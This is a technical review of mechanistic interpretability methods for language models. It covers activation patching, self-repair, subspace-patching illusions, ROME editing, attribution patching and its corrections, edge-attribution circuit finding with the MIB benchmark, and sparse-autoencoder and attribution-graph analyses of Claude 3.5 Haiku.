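The circuit also led to a prediction: if the heads find the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the right name should make the model fail more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John, the rate was 0.4%. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism without changing any activations, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

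### How the corruption and the measure change the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated both the factual and the indirect-object experiments with different settings. For facts, they built 145 pairs of prompts like the Eiffel Tower pair and tested whether adding noise to the subject gave different results from replacing it. Restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a hardly visible one with a replaced subject. When they varied the number of layers restored, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacing tokens gave sharper peaks than adding noise.

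They suspect that noise disrupts the model beyond hiding the subject, and the name mover heads provide some evidence for this. On normal prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. With noise added to the repeated name, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the four heads that steer the name movers should repair this. Doing so restored 104% of the logit difference when the corruption had replaced the token, but only 49% when the corruption was noise.

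The choice of measure also affects the results. The table shows the total effect of MLP outputs at the last subject token divided by their total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the last subject token is special. With noise and logit differences, the middle tokens score higher.

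Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the answer. In one indirect-object test, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a drop of 0.027 or more. Patching one of the two opposing heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads using logit difference, which has no lower limit.

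Restoring several layers together can make an effect look more concentrated than restoring them one at a time. In Meng and colleagues' original setting, the joint effect of three, five or ten neighbouring MLP blocks peaked 1.4 to 1.75 times higher than the sum of their separate effects. The blocks may do something together that none does alone, but in that case the peak measures the effect of the whole group rather than of the layer at its centre.

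The choice of which name to corrupt also changed the circuit found. Changing the second "John" revealed at most one of the three name movers, whereas changing the first mention of both names revealed all three under almost every setting. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens, measuring logit differences, starting with single layers, and trying several choices of which token to replace. Their experiments cover models of up to 6 billion parameters.

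### Later layers that compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began copying the right name. They labeled the eight of these heads with the largest effect "backup name movers". The 5% drop was therefore smaller than the name movers' contribution in the intact model.

For example, suppose head A adds 2 to a logit and a later head B adds 0.5. When a researcher removes A, B's contribution rises by 1.3 to 1.8, so the logit falls by only 0.7. A's direct effect, the amount it adds to the final logit, is 2, while the total effect of removing it is 0.7.

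McGrath and colleagues compared a layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely token with the effect of removing the layer, using factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family. For most prompts and layers, removal lowered the logit by less than the direct effect. It should have lowered the logit by at least that much if later layers only used the removed layer's output or broke without it. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer after they removed attention layer 18. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit, also lowered it less.

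Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 developed backup components because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Chinchilla also has backup components but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda extended the evidence to several model families and sizes in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), using ordinary training text instead of a narrow task. Compensation for a single removed head was usually partial and varied widely between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. One cause is the final layer normalisation. Removing a head can shrink the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Compensation therefore does not always come from dedicated backup components.

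In practice, researchers can measure direct and total effects separately, and repeat the search after removing the heads already found, as Wang and colleagues did. The direct effect describes what a head added in the original run, while the total effect better indicates what the model would do without the head.

### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Information in a transformer often lies along a direction that combines many neurons, so researchers also patch a single direction, or a subspace of several directions, within a component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output through a route the model does not normally use.

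A small network illustrates this. It takes an input $x$, computes three hidden numbers, $a = x$, $b = 0$ and $c = x$, and outputs $2b + c$. Only $c$ carries information about $x$ to the output, since $b$ is always 0 and the output doesn't depend on $a$. Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch the direction $a + b$ with its value from $x = -1$, leaving $a - b$ unchanged.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Output |
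|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x = -1$ | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $x = 1$ with $a + b$ patched | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| $x = 1$ with $a$ and $b$ both patched | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching $a + b$ uses the variation in $a$ to push $b$ to a value it never normally takes. This gives exactly the output for $x = -1$, so the direction wrongly appears to carry the information. Patching $a$ and $b$ completely has no effect, which reveals the mistake. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect can easily produce one like $a + b$.

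Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They do not reject subspace patching altogether. They also present a case where the patched direction seemed genuine, and there earlier circuit analysis had shown where to look.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Even if they are right about the definition, the toy network shows that an effect on the output doesn't establish where the model stores information. Patching the whole component as well is a useful check. Makelov and colleagues' demonstrations used GPT-2 models, so they don't show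 how common the problem is in larger, newer models.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP block, $W$, as a store that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k_*$ is the block's internal activation at the last token of the subject, averaged over several contexts. An optimiser finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME then changes the matrix to

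$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from the keys in Wikipedia text, keeps changes to other stored values small.

In a test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, which makes no assumption about where the fact is stored, reached 99.6%. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored in the edited layer.

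In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing results for individual facts with the success of edits at different layers. For ordinary edits, which replace one fact with another, the tracing results did not help identify the best MLP layer to edit. They were related to edit success in one variant of the task, but even there the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

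The tracing results may still be right. Tracing finds activations that bring the old answer back, while an edit adds a vector that has to outweigh the old answer. Because every block adds to the same residual stream, a layer that had no part in recalling the old fact can still supply the new one. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store a fact equally well. Makelov and colleagues offer a related explanation: a rank-one edit resembles a patch along one direction and can work through the same kind of dormant pathway.

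Hase and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-J, a model from 2021. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested ROME on LLaMA-2 7B as well as GPT-2 XL. Edits scored much lower on tests that reversed the statement or used a synonym than on tests that repeated the edited association. This suggests that ROME changes links between particular words more than it changes knowledge.

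*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) raises a similar doubt about circuits in newer models. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including identifying indirect objects, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each example, they used gradients to estimate the effects of patching and selected the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of 1,000 examples.

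Setting these circuits to zero usually hurt accuracy more than removing random components of the same kinds. But on average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits overlapped heavily, mostly in their MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani selected individual MLP neurons instead, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but a typical example shared only about 4% of its selected neurons with the task's circuit. Replacing components with their average values instead of zeros led to the same conclusions. A large drop after removing a component can therefore mean that many tasks depend on it, and removing another task's circuit is a simple way to check for this.

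## Estimating the effects of many components at once

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, which is feasible for the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. But researchers also want to know which connections between components matter, and each component's output reaches every later component through the residual stream. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports roughly 32,000 of these connections, or edges, in GPT-2 small. Patching each edge on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take about 32 million runs. Neurons are even more numerous, with between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons in each of the models that Li and Subramani studied.

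### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2023 as a way to estimate all these effects together. Let $a$ be a component's activation in one run and $a + \delta$ its activation in the other. Let $M(a)$ be the target as a function of that activation, with the rest of the input fixed. Activation patching measures the true change:

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

Attribution patching assumes that the target keeps changing at the rate it has at $a$, so it multiplies the gradient by the difference in activation:

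$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$$

Two forward passes give $a$ and $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The calculation is the same as gradient × input, with the other prompt as the reference. Zhang and Wang scored 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small in 1.6 seconds, using 100 examples and one GPU.

The estimate goes wrong when the target's rate of change varies between the two activations. Suppose $M(a) = a^2$ and patching moves $a$ from 1 to 3. The true change is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2 and the activation changes by 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 2 = 4, which understates the effect. If patching instead moves $a$ from 3 to 1, the true change is −8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate is 6 × (−2) = −12, which overstates the size of the effect.

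### Correcting the estimate

A Taylor expansion separates the error into a second-order term and a remainder:

$$\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

$H$ is the Hessian of the target with respect to the activation. In the example, $H$ is 2, so the second-order term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$. Adding it to the first estimate gives 8, which is exact because $a^2$ has no higher-order terms.

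Earlier attempts to fix attribution patching focused on the curvature at the patched component, such as how sharply a neuron's non-linearity bends. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

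They compute the whole-network term without ever writing out $H$. Differentiating the gradient's product with $\delta$ gives $H\delta$ directly, which takes one extra backward pass. In practice, the correction takes a little under three times as long as attribution patching. Dividing the second-order term by the first estimate also gives a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

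For $a^2$, the score is 8/8 = 1, which indicates that the error may be as large as the estimate. Here, both are 4. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The score is therefore better for choosing which components to check than for determining which estimates are wrong.

When $\delta$ is large, the remainder matters too, and a single correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang split the patch into $K$ smaller steps and correct each one. For $M(a) = a^3$ from 1 to 3, the true change is 26. One corrected step gives 18, and two give 24. Doubling the number of steps cuts the error from 8 to 2, consistent with their proof that a bound on the error shrinks as $1/K^2$.

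These corrections were tested on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The tasks are identifying an indirect object and recalling a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | Integrated Hessians |
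|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 22.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | – |

The blanks are tests that would have taken too long. On the 8-billion-parameter model, applying Integrated Gradients to one head at a time would have taken about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. On the smaller models, this method was about as accurate as the five-step correction for the same amount of computation.

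The correction works well for indirect objects but leaves most of the error in factual recall. Too few steps probably can't explain the remaining error. With enough steps, Integrated Gradients along a single head's path should give that head's exact effect, but on Pythia-410M its error rose from 17.3% with 10 steps to 18.5% with 35.

The five-step correction also beat Integrated Hessians on all nine of the smaller tests, by 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points. Zhang and Wang explain that Integrated Hessians weights the second-order term by 1/4 instead of 1/2 because it is meant to measure interactions. For $a^2$, adding a term with that weight to the first estimate gives 6 instead of 8. But the full method of Janizek and colleagues also averages the first derivative along the path and would return 8, so the comparison seems to involve only its second-derivative part.

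A bad estimate can leave an important head out of a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 helps detect the repeated name in the indirect-object task and has the seventh-largest effect of all 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimated this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a search that kept the top 20 would have missed it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the one-step correction moved it up to 12th.

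### Scoring edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to connections. A component's input is a sum that includes the output of every earlier component. Patching only the edge from $u$ to $v$ therefore changes the input of $v$ by $\delta_u$, the difference in $u$'s output between the two runs. If $x_v$ is the input of $v$, the edge's score is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \delta_u \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}$$

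The same two forward passes and one backward pass supply every $\delta_u$ and every gradient, and the rest is multiplication.

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the single gradient with an average over several points between the two runs, as Integrated Gradients does. As $a$ goes from 1 to 3, the gradient of $a^2$ averages 4, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives the correct 8. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. One blends the inputs of the two prompts and runs the whole network on each blend. The other blends the activations at each layer, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers.

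Blending the inputs changes all the components together, so EAP-IG doesn't estimate the effect of patching one component alone. In the earlier example of two necessary heads, with the target $ab$, restoring either head alone does nothing, and attribution patching from the corrupted run correctly gives both heads zero. Averaging the gradient as both heads rise together gives each 0.5. Two redundant heads, with the target $\min(1, a + b)$, also get 0.5 each, although removing either alone has no effect. EAP-IG can therefore find heads that patching in a single direction would miss.

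Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the difference in activation but replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation. It needs only one backward pass.

### From a ranking to a circuit

The scores rank the edges, but the researcher still has to decide which ones to keep. The simplest method keeps those with the highest scores. Others add edges greedily or use the ranking only to narrow the search. Khadka keeps the 3,000 highest-scoring edges of GPT-2 small under EAP-IG and trains a network to remove as many of them as it can without changing the model's predictions. On a task it had not trained on, completing a sentence with "he" or "she", the network returned a circuit of 628 edges, and a little extra training reduced it to 390. However, the initial selection limits the result. On one task, completing documentation for code, even all 3,000 edges reached only 0.85 to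 0.92 on a faithfulness measure with a maximum of 1.

To test a circuit $C$, researchers run the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference between the two prompts' answers, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge patched. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and −3 with every edge patched. A circuit that reaches 3 has a faithfulness of 6/7, or 0.86. One that reaches 5.4 has a faithfulness of 1.2, because it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out heads that work against the answer.

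Khadka instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's next-token probabilities and the full model's. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this divergence to the divergence with every edge removed, so it can't exceed 1. Any change from the full model's prediction lowers the score, including one that makes the right answer more likely.

### A common benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method on their own tasks with their own version of faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to make the results comparable. Its circuit track has four tasks: identifying indirect objects, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, but not every model for every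 task, partly because some models can't do some of the tasks. GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly.

Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The benchmark plots faithfulness against size and computes two scores from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model, including its mistakes. In the earlier example, a faithfulness of 1.2 improves the CPR but worsens the CMD.

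The table shows the CMD for several methods, where lower is better, except in the first column. That column is for a model that the researchers trained to use a known circuit, and it gives the probability that a method ranks an edge in that circuit above one outside it. Higher is better in this column, and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Known circuit | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Harder science, Llama |
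|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| activation patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
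| Information Flow Routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs was best on average across both measures. Patching each edge exactly, which EAP is meant to approximate, was best on GPT-2 but did badly elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it takes so long, which may partly explain the result. They also point out that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. So more accurate estimates of individual effects don't guarantee a better circuit, although the two often occur together. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG with blended inputs on both measures in five of the six benchmark settings where they tested it.

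Scores for whole components do badly partly because the benchmark counts all of a kept component's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size, so these circuits quickly become large. Methods that compared the clean prompt with a matched one did better than those that used average activations, but they had the advantage of finding circuits with the same kind of replacement that the benchmark uses to test them.

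*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports that two strategies worked especially well for finding circuits: combining the scores of several methods, and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

### Learning the ranking

Matryoshka Attribution, the method of Arora and colleagues, trains the scores directly to produce good circuits. Every component or edge starts with a score of zero, and each training step has four parts:

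1. Choose at random how many components, $k$, to keep.
2. Turn each score $s_i$ into a mask value $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the method picks $c$ so that the mask values add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each component's output mixed from two sources. A share $\alpha_i$ is what the component would normally compute, and the rest is its value on the other prompt.
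4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model favours its original answer more strongly.

For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when $k = 2$. Raising $k$ raises every mask value and preserves their order, so each larger circuit contains the smaller ones. Because $k$ changes at every step, the final ranking has to work for circuits of all sizes. Earlier methods that learned masks needed separate training for each size.

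After a single training step, the scores equal, on average, those from a form of Integrated Gradients, and further training moves them away from those values. Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods doesn't apply to their method, because only the order of the scores matters. The method learns one ranking for a whole dataset, so it doesn't explain individual predictions.

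The paper reports that the method leads the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so these circuits push the logit difference much further than the model does, which is what their training rewards. The score shows that the method finds components that favour the right answer, but not that the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

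Arora and colleagues themselves name two flaws in the CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can offset poor faithfulness at others. The ten sizes are spaced roughly by factors of two, but the area is measured on a linear scale, so large circuits dominate the score. The range from 50% to 100% of the edges makes up half the scale, while the range from 0.1% to 1% makes up less than a hundredth. A random ranking scores about 0.25 just because the largest circuit is the whole model.

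They also propose compactness, a measure that counts how often the right answer still has a higher logit than the other prompt's answer and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, their method beat Integrated Gradients for some kinds of component and scored slightly lower for others. When trained with small values of $k$, it beat Integrated Gradients more often but had a lower CPR.

### Stable and specific circuits

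A circuit can score well on a benchmark and still change when someone rewords the prompts. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, who found that EAP-IG is unstable when the prompts or its settings change.

Li and Subramani measured how much circuits vary between examples of the same task. They used both EAP-IG and RelP, again keeping the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks. With EAP-IG, in the median case, 88.6% of the components in an example's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples. With RelP, the figure was 78.4%. When they counted only components that appeared in every example's circuit, the average for EAP-IG was 38.5%.

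MLP blocks account for much of this stability. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit of the top 10% contains 23 components. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the task circuits under EAP-IG. If the method nearly always picks 23 components from the same 26 blocks, its circuits will be similar across both prompts and tasks.

The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by 0.23 on average. With EAP-IG alone, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A claim about which components carry out a task therefore needs support from more than one method, or from direct patching.

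RelP's circuits were somewhat more specific than those from EAP-IG. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 0.7 points under EAP-IG. For circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 26.8 points under RelP and 29.4 under EAP-IG. However, removing the neuron circuit for identifying indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged.

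Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. When they did this for addition, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing these components reduced accuracy on the remaining tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

This affects how to interpret circuits that work for several tasks. Arora and colleagues found that rankings learned on one task often transfer to related ones, and that the same two heads in Llama rank highly for tasks involving addition, subtraction and months. They take the transfer as a sign that the rankings generalise, but a ranking would also transfer if its top components were ones that every task needs.

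## Attributing outputs to learned features

A score for a neuron or an attention head measures its effect but not what it computed. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say one likely reason is superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

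Suppose two neurons represent three concepts. Texas activates only the first, capitals activate only the second, and sport activates both in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8. On a text about sport, the neurons have values of 3 and 4. If the target's gradient is 1 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second, gradient × input gives them scores of 3 and 2. These scores are correct, but someone who knows the neurons from texts about Texas and capitals will misread them as evidence of those concepts. It would be clearer to give the total score of 5 to a single "sport" direction, (0.6, 0.8), which also has an activation of 5 on this text.

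### Sparse autoencoders and feature circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions, called features. It rebuilds a model's activation vector $x$ from a long list of features, using only a few at a time:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the SAE does not reconstruct. Training penalises both this error and the sum of the activations. In the example, the "sport" feature adds 5 to the sum, while "Texas" and "capital" together add 3 + 4 = 7, so training favours the single feature. The SAE is trained without concept labels, and people label the features afterwards, mainly by reading the texts that activate them.

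Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) built circuits from these features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many features as each vector has entries. They treated every feature as a component of the model, and each SAE's error as one more component. They estimated the effect of patching each component using Integrated Gradients with ten steps, because attribution patching underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues designed to learn a ranking of components, can also score SAE features, and it too scores the error separately.

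Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on subject-verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Crowdworkers also rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons. However, the SAE errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and removing the residual stream's errors severely disrupted the model. The circuit the researchers annotated by hand had 86 components and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

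They also used feature labels to correct a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. The table shows accuracy on balanced data, where 50% accuracy for gender would mean that the classifier's predictions no longer reveal it.

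| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups, profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The four groups are male and female professors and nurses. The person chose the features by their meaning, without any data that separated gender from profession, so the labels must have been at least roughly right.

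### From features to a graph

An SAE describes what a vector contains, but not how an MLP block computed it. A transcoder predicts the block's output from its input, using rarely active features in place of neurons. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) pointed out that transcoder features affect one another linearly if the attention weights stay fixed. One forward and one backward pass are then enough to find a circuit.

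Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, built on this idea to draw attribution graphs, which trace a single prediction back through features to the prompt. They use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and write to the outputs of the MLP blocks from that layer onwards. Replacing all of a model's MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. They tested an 18-layer model and a transcoder with 10 million features on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts.

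A replacement model that is wrong half the time can't explain the original, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add a constant, called an error node, to restore the part of each MLP output that the transcoder missed. They also freeze the attention weights and the layer normalisation divisors at their original values. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

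With these parts frozen, the only non-linearity left is each feature's own activation threshold. If $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$, the edge from $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $h_t$ is the input to feature $t$ before its threshold. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose $a_s$ is 3, and one head with an attention weight of 0.5 carries the feature to another position, where $t$ reads it with a strength of 0.8. The weight is then 0.4 and the edge is 1.2. If another feature contributes 0.9 and an error node 0.3, $h_t$ is 2.4, and an eighth of it has no explanation. This is gradient × input on the corrected model, and like CP-LRP, it gives no credit for influencing attention weights.

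Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the software then prunes it. It makes all edge weights positive and then, as CAGE does for generated text, rescales them and adds up the paths to the output. It keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, which typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold. Because the signs are gone, two paths that cancel each other out still count as influential.

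Finally, the researchers group related features by hand. In a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this task, so the researchers put all three in one group. None of the automated methods they tried could produce all the groups they needed.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

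In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then activate features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes two steps, but that a shortcut also contributes.

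They tested this on the original model by inhibiting groups of features, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the group that promotes capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

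In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They found the model's California features by running the same question about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer. Some swaps with places that aren't US states worked only when the researchers activated the new features more strongly.

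Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is uninformative. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so Ameisen and colleagues hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer. Within that range, direct effects match the graph automatically. Effects in later layers and in the output are the real test. The researchers also usually choose the range that gives the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

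In a broader test, researchers removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of the removal. When the researchers made the same change in the corrected replacement model and the original model, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains than for long ones.

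### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these describe only a small part of what the model did.

Error nodes, which represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct, are one reason attribution graphs only partly explain a model's outputs. Haiku's transcoder had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, and errors accumulate along a path. In a graph of the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to words in the prompt and the rest to error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the prompt. When Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes,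 so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

Features can also be narrower than the concepts people want to study. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The graphs leave out inactive features, though a feature's inactivity can help explain an output. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining an invented answer requires knowing why those features were off.

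A cross-layer transcoder can make a graph too simple. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed that path into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model builds up the concept gradually.

Freezing attention causes the most obvious gap. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Similarly, when Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified B as the right answer.

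### Explaining where attention goes

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that is looking (the query, $q$) and one from the position it might attend to (the key, $k$). Writing both as sums of SAE features gives

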